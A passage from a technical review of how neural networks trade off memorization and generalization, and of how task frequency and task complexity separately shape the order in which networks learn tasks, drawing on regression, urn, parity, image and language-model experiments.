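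Carroll and colleagues studied this transition with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters. Each training run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 fresh sequences per step. The number of tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768 (2¹⁵) across runs, and one additional run used a new task for every sequence. All runs started from the same weights, and each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones.

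With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended close to the memorizing predictor, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. With 182 and 256 tasks they ended in between, and their loss was still falling slowly. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression before rising to the memorizing predictor's level. With 6 or 8 tasks, this loss dipped only partially.

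The loss on new tasks doesn't measure how the network handles the tasks it is being trained on. Carroll and colleagues therefore recorded every network's predictions at every checkpoint on 512 sequences from a task that all the training sets shared. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction largely separated memorization from ridge regression, although neither ideal predictor was included in the analysis. It depended mainly on the third to fifth predictions in a sequence, where the ideal predictors still differ a good deal. As M rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning to memorization.

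The first two directions explain only 27.5% of the variation, and even a random walk produces curved paths in such a plot. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because it coincides with the turn in the loss on new tasks. They found similar behavior in three smaller transformers, but they don't report how much the results vary with the random starting weights.

### Why a few tasks are simpler to memorize

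With a single task, the memorizing solution multiplies x by one fixed list of eight numbers and ignores the context. This is more accurate than ridge regression and also simpler, because ridge regression has to combine the earlier pairs and invert a matrix. With 128 tasks, the memorizing solution has to store 1,024 numbers and compare the context with every stored task, while ridge regression stays the same however many tasks there are.

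Carroll and colleagues use the Bayesian trade-off between loss and LLC to predict three kinds of training run, treating training time as a rough stand-in for the number of examples.

| Number of tasks | Memorization compared with ridge regression | Predicted course | Where they saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Much more accurate and simpler | Straight to memorization | 1 to 4 tasks |
| Intermediate | More accurate but more complex | Ridge regression first, then memorization | Clearly with 16 to 128 tasks |
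| Many | Slightly more accurate but much more complex | Ridge regression to the end of training | 362 tasks or more |

Because the transition was already known, the match with the last column is weak evidence for the explanation. The estimated LLCs are a better test. The LLC depends on the network, so Carroll and colleagues could not compute it for the ideal predictors. They instead estimated it for fully trained networks, using those trained on few tasks to represent memorization and those trained on many to represent ridge regression.

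As predicted, the estimated LLC of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the transient general solution began to appear. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, even though a memorizing network has to store more with each added task. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may not fully approximate the memorizing predictor.

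The sampler may also contribute. With their settings, the sampler takes roughly 1,300/h steps to settle in a direction of curvature h, and they discarded the first 2,500 steps. Since rarer tasks contribute less curvature, the estimate could miss a growing part of the memorizing solution's complexity as tasks are added.

The evidence is also weak for the smallest and largest numbers of tasks. The final networks trained on the fewest tasks should show that memorizing a few tasks is simple, but the sampler had not fully settled in them. At 362 tasks and above, no network ended training at the memorizing solution, so the LLC of this supposedly much more complex solution could not be measured.

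Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC through training. In some runs at the lower end of the intermediate range, the LLC jumped about when the network began to move away from ridge regression, which is consistent with a move to a more complex solution. With more tasks, the jump was weaker or absent. The LLC also fell late in training in every run, even the one without a fixed set of tasks, which may have hidden the change they were looking for.

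### A formula for the whole course of training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a quantitative model and tested it in three settings:

- In the urn setting, each task is an urn with its own random mix of colored balls. The network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. The memorizing predictor weighs the urns from training. The generalizing one adds one to the count of each color and divides by the total, so with eight colors and four reds in ten draws, it gives red a probability of 5/18, or 28%.
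- The regression setting is the one described above, with minor changes.
- In the classification setting, the network sees noisy items with labels, then a noisy copy of one of those items, whose label it must predict. The memorizing predictor recalls the labels of the items from training and ignores the context. The generalizing predictor finds the most similar items in the context and copies their labels.

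In all three, a small transformer moved between the two predictors as the number of tasks and the amount of training changed. At intermediate task diversity, it came close to the generalizing predictor first and the memorizing one later. In 2023, Singh, Chan and colleagues had already reported the loss of in-context learning in classification.

For a network trained for N steps, Wurgaft and colleagues write the log-odds of memorization against generalization as

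η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β.

Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training mixture. The second term is the difference in complexity, ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), where K_mem and K_gen are the description lengths of the two predictors in bits. The model's prediction is a weighted average of the two ideal predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorization.

The exponent 1 − α comes from the assumption that the loss falls as a power of training time, so each step provides less evidence than the last. If α were 0.5, four times as many steps would provide twice the evidence. The complexity term comes from the assumption that the prior probability of a predictor with complexity K is proportional to 2^(−K^β).

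To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, added any table of tasks it needed, compressed the result with four standard programs, and took the size of the smallest file. They then chose α, β and γ to make the model's predictions match the transformer's.

They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, context length, input dimension and network width. For each combination, they trained 11 networks with different numbers of tasks and fitted one set of three parameters to 80% of the pairs of task count and training time. They left out the earliest part of training, when the network resembled neither predictor.

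| Setting | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation between predicted weight and observed position |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Regression | R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The observed position in the last column ranges from 0, when the transformer's predictions match the generalizing predictor, to 1, when they match the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the model to this quantity directly.

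Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

N* = (ΔK^β/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks increases the complexity term and reduces ΔL, and the outer exponent amplifies both effects, so N* should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in the urn setting with up to 512 tasks. To see the transition at the two highest task counts, they trained for up to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and up to 10 million with 512, lowering the learning rate over time. In both cases, the network moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula predicts.

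### How much the fit proves

The simplicity bias is built into this model's prior, so a good fit can't explain where the bias comes from. The fit is still informative because β was free to vary, and at β = 0 the complexity term vanishes. If the networks had always followed the more accurate predictor, the fit could have shown it. The fitted values instead indicate that something delays memorization, and that the delay grows with the number of tasks.

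The obstacle to memorization could be something other than description length. A table of random numbers hardly compresses, so its compressed size grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks. Any other obstacle that grows as a power of that number might fit about as well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested simpler versions of the formula, and all did worse. Without β, the penalty on complexity was much too strong, and without α, memorization came too fast. But they didn't test a different kind of obstacle in place of description length.

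In three classification conditions, compressed size did not correctly predict the transformer's behavior. The transformer tended strongly to memorize when there were few items, although the memorizing and generalizing programs compressed to about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in these cases, which restored a good fit. They acknowledge that this is a limitation of their measure, since an operation that takes one line of Python may be difficult for a transformer.

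The LLC avoids that problem because it depends on the network, but this means researchers can measure it only for solutions that a network has reached. They can compute compressed size for any predictor they can program, including one that memorizes 10,000 tasks.

Complexity also enters the two formulas differently, so they are less alike than they appear. In the free-energy formula, it multiplies log n, so the penalty keeps growing with the data. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the penalty is constant, because they add up the prior weight of all parameters that compute a predictor exactly. In a network with continuous parameters, such a set normally has zero volume, and the log n term comes from the parameters close to it.

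The experiments also leave open whether complexity or rarity delays memorization. Adding tasks makes the memorizing solution more complex, but it also makes each task rarer. The turning points that Carroll and colleagues published, where the loss on new tasks was lowest, allow a rough comparison:

| Number of tasks | Step at the turning point | Sequences seen from each task by then |
|---|---|---|
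| 16 | 2,570 | 164,000 |
| 32 | 3,180 | 102,000 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 147,000 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 118,000 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 119,000 |

As the number of tasks grows sixteenfold, the number of sequences per task shows no clear trend, staying between about 73,000 and 165,000 for all nine task counts tested in this range. A network that needs a fixed amount of training on each task would produce the same pattern, even if complexity had no effect. The two-task linear model also behaved this way under gradient flow. However, the learning rate was still rising during these steps, so later steps moved the weights further.

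Carroll and colleagues also describe an explanation based on rarity, from *Toward understanding in-context vs. in-weight learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In that account, a network at first classifies examples of rare classes more accurately by using the context than by using what it has stored in its weights. Once it has seen enough examples of a class, the stored information becomes more accurate.

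Takeover times in the urn setting grow faster than the number of tasks, so each task needs more of its own sequences when there are more tasks. Rarity alone does not easily explain this. But having more tasks also reduces the accuracy gained from memorizing, which would weaken the gradient towards it. An experiment would have to hold both task frequency and this gain fixed to isolate the effect of complexity.

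### When the data alone favor each solution

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the order in which the two solutions appear in the urn setting by counting how many numbers a learner has to estimate for each, without assuming a prior that favors short programs. The setting has M urns, c colors, and n training sequences of T draws each.

For the memorizing solution, the learner has to estimate the proportions of c colors in M urns, which are M(c − 1) free numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen consider an ideal Bayesian learner that knows M and c but not the contents of the urns. Its average loss exceeds that of the perfect memorizing predictor by

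M(c − 1)/(2nT),

to leading order. The memorizing solution therefore becomes useful when the total number of draws, nT, passes about Mc.

The generalizing solution is simpler. Apart from a final division, the add-one rule is a linear map from color counts to predictions, with c² numbers to estimate. A learner that fits such a map has an excess loss of about c²/(2nT). The rule is worth having once this error is smaller than G, its average gain over guessing all colors with equal probability. That happens at

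n ≈ c²/(2TG),

a number that doesn't depend on how many urns there are. The general solution comes first if M is much larger than c/(2G).

For 32 colors and 128 draws per sequence, G is about 0.23 nats, so the general solution becomes worthwhile at about 17 sequences, regardless of the number of urns. With 512 urns, the memorizing solution becomes worthwhile at about 128 sequences, and doubling the number of urns doubles this threshold.

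Cagnetta and Christensen tuned the training settings of one-layer transformers, trained them on data sets of different sizes, and compared the results with the theory without fitting any parameters. When they plotted the loss on the training urns against nT/(Mc), the curves for different numbers of colors and urns collapsed onto a single curve, which decayed at the predicted rate. The loss on new urns first fell at a scale that did not depend on M, then rose again near nT = Mc.

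The agreement matters for the Bayesian argument because these experiments vary the amount of data, whereas Carroll et al. and Wurgaft et al. vary the amount of training, with fresh data at every step. Cagnetta and Christensen leave the study of how training proceeds to future work. Their result for the general solution is less secure than their result for memorization because it assumes, without proof, that a transformer in effect fits a linear map.

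They also object to the word "memorizing", because the solution stores the M urns rather than the n sequences, and so predicts new sequences from those urns well. This is generalization within the training mixture, whereas the other solution generalizes to new tasks.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the course of training exactly for a simpler network, a single layer of linear attention with two of its weight matrices merged into one. Merging them makes the network's output linear in its weights. Under gradient flow, the component of the weights along each independent direction approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the curvature of the loss in that direction. No saddle delays learning, unlike in the attention networks with separate matrices that Zhang and colleagues studied.

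When there are fewer training examples than weights, the loss has no curvature in some directions, and without a penalty on large weights, the network never learns anything along them. But every training example in this model has its own task, so the network has no recurring tasks to memorize. The model can explain how fast a network learns to use its context, but not why it would later specialize.

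### Why networks trained on many tasks stay general

In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression. If the free-energy formula governed training, they would eventually have switched to the memorizing solution, which has the lower loss for any finite number of tasks. Carroll and colleagues considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

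A shortage of data is unlikely. Memorizing the 362 tasks requires learning 2,896 numbers, and training supplied about 2.5 billion pairs. If regression follows a law even remotely like the one for urns, an ideal learner would have specialized long before training ended.

Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation. The memorizing solution has an advantage only if the network can approximate it closely enough to beat ridge regression. Smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds, as we would expect if capacity were the limit. Storing 2,896 numbers should be easy for a network with 2.65 million parameters, but the network also has to compare the context with hundreds of tasks in two layers.

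Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorize more. They interpret this as a weaker penalty on complexity, because the fitted β fell as width grew. A capacity limit would have a similar effect, and their data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The networks may also become less able to change. In an earlier study of similar transformers, many weights collapsed towards zero late in training while the estimated LLC fell. Carroll and colleagues saw a similar fall in the LLC at roughly the stage when networks near the threshold would have had to move away from ridge regression. If such a collapse blocks further learning, the networks could stay at the general solution permanently even though a better one exists, as in Boursier and Flammarion's ReLU networks.

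Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, a transformer only gets closer to ridge regression, however long it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network's distance to ridge regression did shrink, but its distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster, so its relative position between the two moved towards memorization throughout training. They think all the networks they examined would probably memorize eventually, though it might take very long.

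At a constant learning rate, however, many of their networks stopped drifting before they reached full memorization, which their formula does not predict. Lowering the learning rate over time helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps (during which the learning rate rises from zero) but failed with 5,000.

For urns, the evidence favors a slow transition to memorization over a threshold number of urns above which networks never memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues saw memorization take over with 512 urns after enough training, and Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers specialized at the predicted amount of data even with many urns. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that networks will inevitably lose the general solution as the data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. For regression, it is still unknown whether networks above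 the threshold would ever switch to memorization.

A network may also keep both solutions. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on rolls of biased dice (urns with six colors), on linear regression, and on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. On sequences from the training tasks, the network's internal activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per task, with weights that approximated the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. On new tasks, the same network could use statistics of the context, encoded in directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors. These directions appeared only when the training mixture contained enough tasks.

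Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and it gives the memorizing predictor a single weight at each point in training. If the network uses different methods for different sequences, that weight may not describe how the network handles a new task.

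## Experiments that vary task frequency and task complexity separately

The task-diversity experiments changed two things at once, because adding tasks to a mixture makes the memorizing solution more complex and each task rarer. Much of the other evidence for simplicity bias has the same weakness. *Position*, which warned that networks may just favor frequent patterns, also suggests that patterns with simple statistics may be common in nature or made common by the way people collect data. A network with no preference for simplicity would then still learn simple things first. The paper does not test this possibility.

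Simple patterns tend to be more common partly for logical reasons. Adding a condition to a pattern makes its description longer and can't make the pattern more common. For example, every text that contains the phrase "the old mill" also contains the word "old", so the phrase can't be more common than the word. Watching what networks learn first from natural data therefore can't show whether they learn a pattern early because it is simple or because it is common.

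A controlled experiment could separate the effects of task frequency and task complexity by including both simple and complex tasks, each at a high and at a low frequency. The most informative comparison is between a rare simple task and a common complex one, because a bias towards simplicity and a bias towards frequency predict opposite learning orders. The researchers would have to measure complexity by something other than learning time, or "networks learn complex tasks late" would be true by definition. The tasks should also offer the same possible reduction in loss, since a larger possible reduction speeds up learning.

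### Which features a narrow network keeps

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design with a mixture of 32 linear-regression tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task depends on its own block of them. The target for each task consists of several features. Feature j has a strength λⱼ, the amount by which getting that feature right reduces the network's squared error on the task. The network compresses the input into N weighted sums, which are the same for every task, and then applies a separate linear readout for each task.

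The strengths fall from one feature to the next. If they fall slowly, the network needs many features to predict the target well, and Huang and colleagues call such a task complex. They define the utility of feature j of task k as its frequency times its strength:

u = πₖ λₖⱼ.

The best network of width N provably keeps the N features with the highest utility. The tasks use separate inputs, so the loss of the mixture is the sum of the utilities of the features the network leaves out. Keeping the N features with the highest utility minimizes this sum, and blending several features in one unit does no better.

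Take two tasks with frequencies 0.85 and 0.15, both with strengths 1/j². The features then rank as follows:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.213 |
| 3 | Rare task, feature 1 | 0.150 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.094 |
| 5 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.053 |
| 6 | Rare task, feature 2 | 0.038 |
| 7 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.034 |

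A network of width 2 learns nothing about the rare task. At width 3 it keeps two common features and one rare one, and at width 6 it keeps four common features and two rare ones. If each task has infinitely many features, the remaining error on the rare task falls from 39% of its initial value at width 3 to 24% at width 6, while the error on the common task falls from 24% to 13%. In a very wide network, the common task gets only about 2.4 times as many features as the rare one, although it is 5.7 times as frequent, because the strength of a task's jth feature falls with the square of j.

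Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on fresh data for 100,000 steps. They made the frequency of the k-th task proportional to 1/k^β and tried several values of β. With β = 1, the most common task supplied 25% of the examples and the rarest 0.8%. The j-th feature of every task had strength 1/j² (an appendix gives 1/j). The networks' final losses and the features they kept closely matched the theorem. When they trained networks of six of these widths for a million steps, the networks still made no progress on the tasks that had not fit. In a simpler version with one feature per task, the network learned the k-th most common task once its width reached about k.

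The theorem is about what this report calls final choice. Huang and colleagues expect training to acquire the features in the same order, but don't prove it.

Most of these experiments varied only frequency. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues also varied complexity, so that covering 90% of a task's signal took between 2 and 12 features, or between 4 and 7 in a milder version. Utility still predicted the losses. But the most common task was always the simplest, and the rarest was always the most complex, so frequency and complexity changed together.

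Surprisingly, greater complexity could also make networks learn a feature earlier in this setup. According to the appendix, the first feature of every task has a strength of 1, so a task becomes more complex only if its later features become stronger, which gives it more total error to remove. In the version with the widest range, networks learned the third feature of the rarest and most complex task before some of the later features of more common tasks.

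The theorem predicts something different for tasks with the same total strength. Suppose a task with frequency 0.85 spreads a total strength of 1 evenly over 20 features, while a task with frequency 0.15 has all of it in a single feature. Each feature of the common task then has a utility of 0.0425, and the rare task's one feature has a utility of 0.15, so a network of width 1 would learn the rare task perfectly and the common one not at all. None of the experiments includes this comparison, which would best separate frequency from complexity.

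### Why a narrow network forgets rare examples

Throughout training, each example of the rare task moves a narrow network's weights slightly in the right direction. Huang and colleagues use a one-unit network to explain why this progress doesn't accumulate. Suppose the unit points almost exactly along the feature of a common task, but is tilted by a small angle θ towards the feature of a rare task. With learning rate η, an example of the rare task multiplies θ by about 1 + 2η, and an example of the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η. At η = 0.01, ten common examples reduce a gain in θ to 82% of its size, and a hundred reduce it to 13%.

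With a second unit, one can specialize in the common task and leave the other free for the rare one. More generally, examples of the common tasks change the weights only while the network still makes errors on them. Let δ be the remaining error on the common tasks, weighted by frequency, and λ₁ the highest utility among their features. The size of their combined gradient is then at most

2√(λ₁δ).

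A wide network can make δ small, and the common tasks then hardly disturb what it has learned from rare examples. In a narrow network, δ stays large because some common features don't fit. A rare feature can displace the weakest common feature only if it has higher utility. In the example above, the first rare feature (utility 0.150) can't displace the second common one (0.213) from a network of width 2, but it can displace the third (0.094) from a network of width 3.

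Huang and colleagues tested the role of forgetting by changing the spacing of the rare examples while keeping their overall frequency at about 0.06%. They withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. After the longest gap, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in the batch came from the rare task. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch but lost nearly all of it before the next one, while wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next. Longer gaps reduced final performance on the rare task at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

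This experiment held frequency and complexity constant, so neither can explain why the results differed between gaps. A network can learn one task and keep forgetting another even when both have an average frequency of 0.06%.

### Invented tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then added invented tasks to the training text of language models. They used OLMo, an open model design, in five sizes, which they label as 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models for about 50,000 steps on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

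Both tasks use the same 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of the tokens and must predict a third token that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, it must predict the token for the sum of the two numbers modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. A model that only memorizes the training pairs does poorly on the test pairs, so test accuracy shows whether it has learned the hidden order or the rule for addition.

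The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At one example per batch, each training pair appears about ten times during the run, and at the lowest frequency, about once.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. When only the frequency of the comparison task varied, models learned the task earlier the more often it occurred. On the addition task, only the larger models generalized to the test pairs, and only at higher frequencies.

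For the comparison task, the effect of model size depended on the task's frequency. With between 10 and 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, although larger models reached these losses sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models' losses on the task levelled off one after another, while those of larger models kept falling. These plateaus are less conclusive than those in the regression networks, because Huang and colleagues did not train the language models for much longer to see whether the plateaus would end.

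In one model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded the order of the 100 tokens. Changing the value along that direction changed the model's answer as predicted in 96% of cases. This feature appeared faster in larger models and at higher task frequencies.

One test for interference measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the comparison task, using the neurons most involved in that task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (with a spread of 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Size alone would produce some of this difference, because random directions overlap more in a space with fewer dimensions. The result fits the forgetting account but doesn't show that the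 overlap caused the smaller model's failure.

The spacing of examples mattered here too. At an average of one example per batch, the model ended with a higher loss on the task when the examples came in groups of 100 every 100 batches than when one came in every batch. Small gaps made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues varied frequency over a 10,000-fold range without changing the task, so these runs are good evidence about frequency but not about complexity. Although the paper's abstract mentions tasks of varying complexity, Huang and colleagues say they focused on frequency in this part because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. Comparison seems simpler than addition, but they did not measure how much simpler, and they trained on texts of different lengths for the two tasks.

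### Parity tasks that differ only in frequency

Older work separated task frequency from task complexity by making all the tasks equally complex. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues introduced multitask sparse parity. Each input has a string of random bits and a flag that marks the task, and the network must compute the parity of a small set of bits specific to that task. The researchers made task frequency fall as a power of the task's rank, and proposed that networks acquire skills like these abruptly, one at a time. They suggested that the smooth improvement of large models might be the sum of many such jumps.

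In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) represented each skill by a product of two weights. This leads to the same equation as the two-task linear network, so a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. They compared this model with a two-layer network trained on five tasks, each the parity of three bits out of 32. The task frequencies were proportional to 1/k^1.6, so the most common task supplied 59% of the examples and the rarest 4.5%. The model predicts that learning the rarest task takes 13 times as long as learning the most common one.

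The model has its skills built in, whereas a real network must first learn which bits are relevant. To account for this, Nam and colleagues slowed the model's learning by a factor of 22, using a single constant fitted to a network trained on one task. The model then predicted when the network learned each of the five tasks, and they obtained an equivalent result for a transformer. So when tasks are equally complex, their frequencies can be enough to predict the order in which a network learns them and roughly when it does so.

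The effect of task frequency depends on the optimizer. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) varied the two settings that control how Adam averages past gradients and found that they changed how fast the loss fell during training on multitask sparse parity. None of the settings exactly reproduced the relationship between task frequencies and loss that the paper's simple theory predicts. As the earlier calculation for Adam suggested, a tenfold difference in frequency need not produce a tenfold difference in learning time.

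Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added complexity to this picture. They consider a computation that a share p of the examples needs. Only those examples push the weights towards it, so each step makes progress in proportion to p. If the weights have to travel a distance d, and each relevant example provides an average push s, the learning time is

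T ∝ κ/p, where κ = d/s.

They call κ the conditional complexity because it depends on what the network has already learned. A network that can square a number has a much shorter way to compute x⁸ than one that can't.

The formula helps organize the problem, but we can learn little about simplicity from it alone. Minniti and colleagues define κ by how far and how fast the weights move, so a computation with a high κ is by definition slow to learn. The formula becomes a testable claim about complexity only if κ agrees with a measure that researchers can take before training, such as the number of bits in a parity.

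One experiment used 64 equally complex tasks of different frequencies, each of which was to compute the parity of two bits. The network mostly learned the more common tasks earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that it learned the tasks exactly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

### When the harder task is more common

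Some parity experiments include tasks of different complexity. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), an input can have several flags on at once. If each flag alone specifies the parity of three bits, two flags together specify the parity of six. The harder tasks are combinations of the easier ones. Minniti and colleagues cite this work for the finding that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

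Minniti and colleagues combined parities in another way. A "parent" task asks for the parity of a few bits. A "child" task computes its own parity and returns 0 if both that parity and the parent's answer are 1, and 1 otherwise. They varied only how often the two kinds of task occurred. The network learned the parents first when the children were 1.1 times as common as the parents, but learned most of the children first when they were five times as common. These results are medians over three training runs.

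This experiment comes closer than the regression experiments to comparing a rare simple task with a common complex one. When the complex task was sufficiently more frequent, the network learned it first. When the difference in frequency was small, the network learned the simpler task first even though it was slightly rarer, which at first sight means that complexity matters too.

But each child task contains the parent's parity. If the network uses that parity for both tasks, examples of both help it learn the parent, so the parent's computation is used more often than the child's even when the child task is more common. Frequency alone could therefore explain the order at a ratio of 1.1. It explains the order at a ratio of five less well, unless the network learned the child tasks directly, without using the parent's answer. Minniti and colleagues favor this interpretation because a model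 that treats the tasks as separate matched the network's loss more closely at that ratio.

Abbe and colleagues' experiment with products of input coordinates avoids this difficulty. Every example contained all four products, so differences in frequency can't explain why the network learned them from shortest to longest, at least in that setting.

### Equal groups of unequal difficulty

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, held frequency constant in a different way, using natural images. They looked for pairs of categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, that are easy or hard for a network to tell apart. ResNet-18, the image classifier also used in the LLC experiments, easily separates flowers from aquatic mammals but often confuses medium-sized mammals with carnivores. Bell and Sagun combined these two pairs into one problem,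 with the same number of images from each. The network had to give one answer for flowers and medium-sized mammals, and the other for aquatic mammals and carnivores.

The network learned the easy pair much faster. It eventually classified all the training images in both pairs correctly, but its accuracy on new images stayed lower for the hard pair.

One pair is harder, so accuracy would probably differ even if the pairs did not compete. To measure this expected gap, Bell and Sagun trained separate networks on each pair. They then divided the gap under joint training by the expected gap, and estimated the ratio from 30 such problems. For ResNet-18 the ratio was 1.19 ± 0.12, so joint training widened the gap by about a fifth, though this estimate is quite uncertain. For LeNet, a much smaller and older classifier, it was 0.84 ± 0.04. Bell and Sagun suggest that the simplest models may show no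 widening because they do poorly on every group.

Widening ResNet-18 lowered the ratio almost to 1, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that tasks compete less in wider networks. The ratio was highest early in training, at around 1.2, so stopping early would leave the harder group further behind. A penalty on large weights barely changed the ratio, but a penalty on how strongly the output responds to the input lowered it below 1.

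In another test, Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, with the same number of images and the same age distribution for each annotator-assigned racial label. The network did worst on faces labelled as Black, and all but one of the gaps between this group and the others were wider than expected from training on each group separately. The gaps for faces labelled as white were narrower than expected. Bell and Sagun then gave the network about 1.6 times as many images of faces labelled as Black. In a separate run, they kept the original images but sampled those of this group twice as often. Both changes narrowed the gaps, and the extra images helped more. A higher frequency can therefore partly make up for greater difficulty.

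These results show that equal group sizes don't guarantee equal learning, but they are weaker evidence that complexity is the reason. Bell and Sagun measure difficulty by a network's accuracy, and a group can be difficult because its images are blurry or ambiguous rather than because it needs a complex rule. Groups of equal size can also contain patterns of unequal frequency. If carnivores vary more in pose and background than flowers do, each visual pattern that identifies a carnivore appears in fewer images, so frequency could still explain the difference in learning.

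### One mechanism for many tasks

Counting tasks can also be misleading when a network uses one mechanism for several of them. Turner and Barak studied this in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (2023), using recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. In each task, the network receives brief pulses and must produce a certain output between them, such as holding one of two values or oscillating. To do this, its internal state settles into an attractor, a point or a repeating path to which nearby states return.

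Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on each of several pairs of tasks. Each task had its own input and output channel, so a network could use the same attractors for both tasks or different ones. When each trial involved one task and the other task's output didn't matter, nearly all the networks used shared attractors. When the unused output had to stay at zero, they developed separate ones.

The number of unstable directions in a network's dynamics is a rough count of its separate mechanisms. Turner and Barak trained networks to hold a value for each of two to six tasks. When the unused outputs didn't matter, the networks developed a single unstable direction, regardless of the number of tasks. When the unused outputs had to stay at zero, or when all the tasks ran at once, networks trained on more tasks developed more unstable directions.

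The order of learning explains this. At the start of training, the effect of every input eventually fades and the state returns to zero. Training then creates a first attractor away from zero, and inputs from both tasks begin to lead to it. If the network can reduce the loss on both tasks using this attractor, nothing pushes it to create another.

Turner and Barak also retrained networks that had already developed separate attractors, with added noise, under the conditions that normally lead to shared ones. The attractors stayed separate. So the bias here comes from the order in which networks find solutions: they reach the shared solution because they find it first, and they do not return to it once they have a more complex solution that works. A learner that weighed all solutions by their complexity would be expected to return to the shared one.

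When several tasks share a mechanism, the network trains that mechanism more often than it sees any one of the tasks. Suppose fifty tasks each supply 2% of the examples and all need the same mechanism. Every example trains the mechanism, so a network could learn it early and then need only a small addition for each task. It would learn a single task that also supplies 2% of the examples but needs its own mechanism much later. A researcher who compared only task frequencies would attribute this difference to complexity, though much of it could be due to how often the network uses each mechanism.

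### How much is frequency and how much is complexity

If learning time is proportional to κ/p, making a task ten times rarer has the same effect as making it ten times more complex. The Bayesian crossover also depended only on a ratio of this kind. There is therefore no general answer to how much of the learning order comes from frequency and how much from complexity, just as there is none to how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. But it can be possible to say how much of the variation in a particular mixture comes from each. If the tasks' frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000 and their complexities by a factor of ten, frequency will determine most of the order.

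Frequency can matter more than complexity in many mixtures, because task frequencies can easily span several orders of magnitude. But complexity can also have a large effect. Under Abbe and colleagues' conjecture, going from a leap of 3 to a leap of 4 with 100 inputs would multiply the training time by about 100. Making the task 100 times rarer would have the same effect under gradient flow.

Experimenters who define the tasks themselves can, in principle, separate the effects of frequency and complexity. They can change how often a task occurs without changing the task, and they can replace the task with a harder one at the same frequency. A single training run is not enough, because many combinations of frequency and complexity would lead the network to learn the tasks in the same order.

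Natural data poses a further difficulty because it isn't already divided into tasks. A sentence can count as an example of English, of a question, or of a question about tax law, and the broader categories are both simpler and more common. The relevant frequency is that of the computations the network uses, which researchers can know only by studying the trained network. The suggestion in *Position* is therefore hard to confirm or refute from natural data alone.

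Adding invented tasks to natural text, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. The missing experiment would measure the complexity of several such tasks in advance, then train models on every combination of complexity and frequency. If a model learned a rare comparison rule before a much more common but more complicated one, a preference for frequent patterns could not explain that order.

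## Experiments in which a simple cue competes with a reliable one

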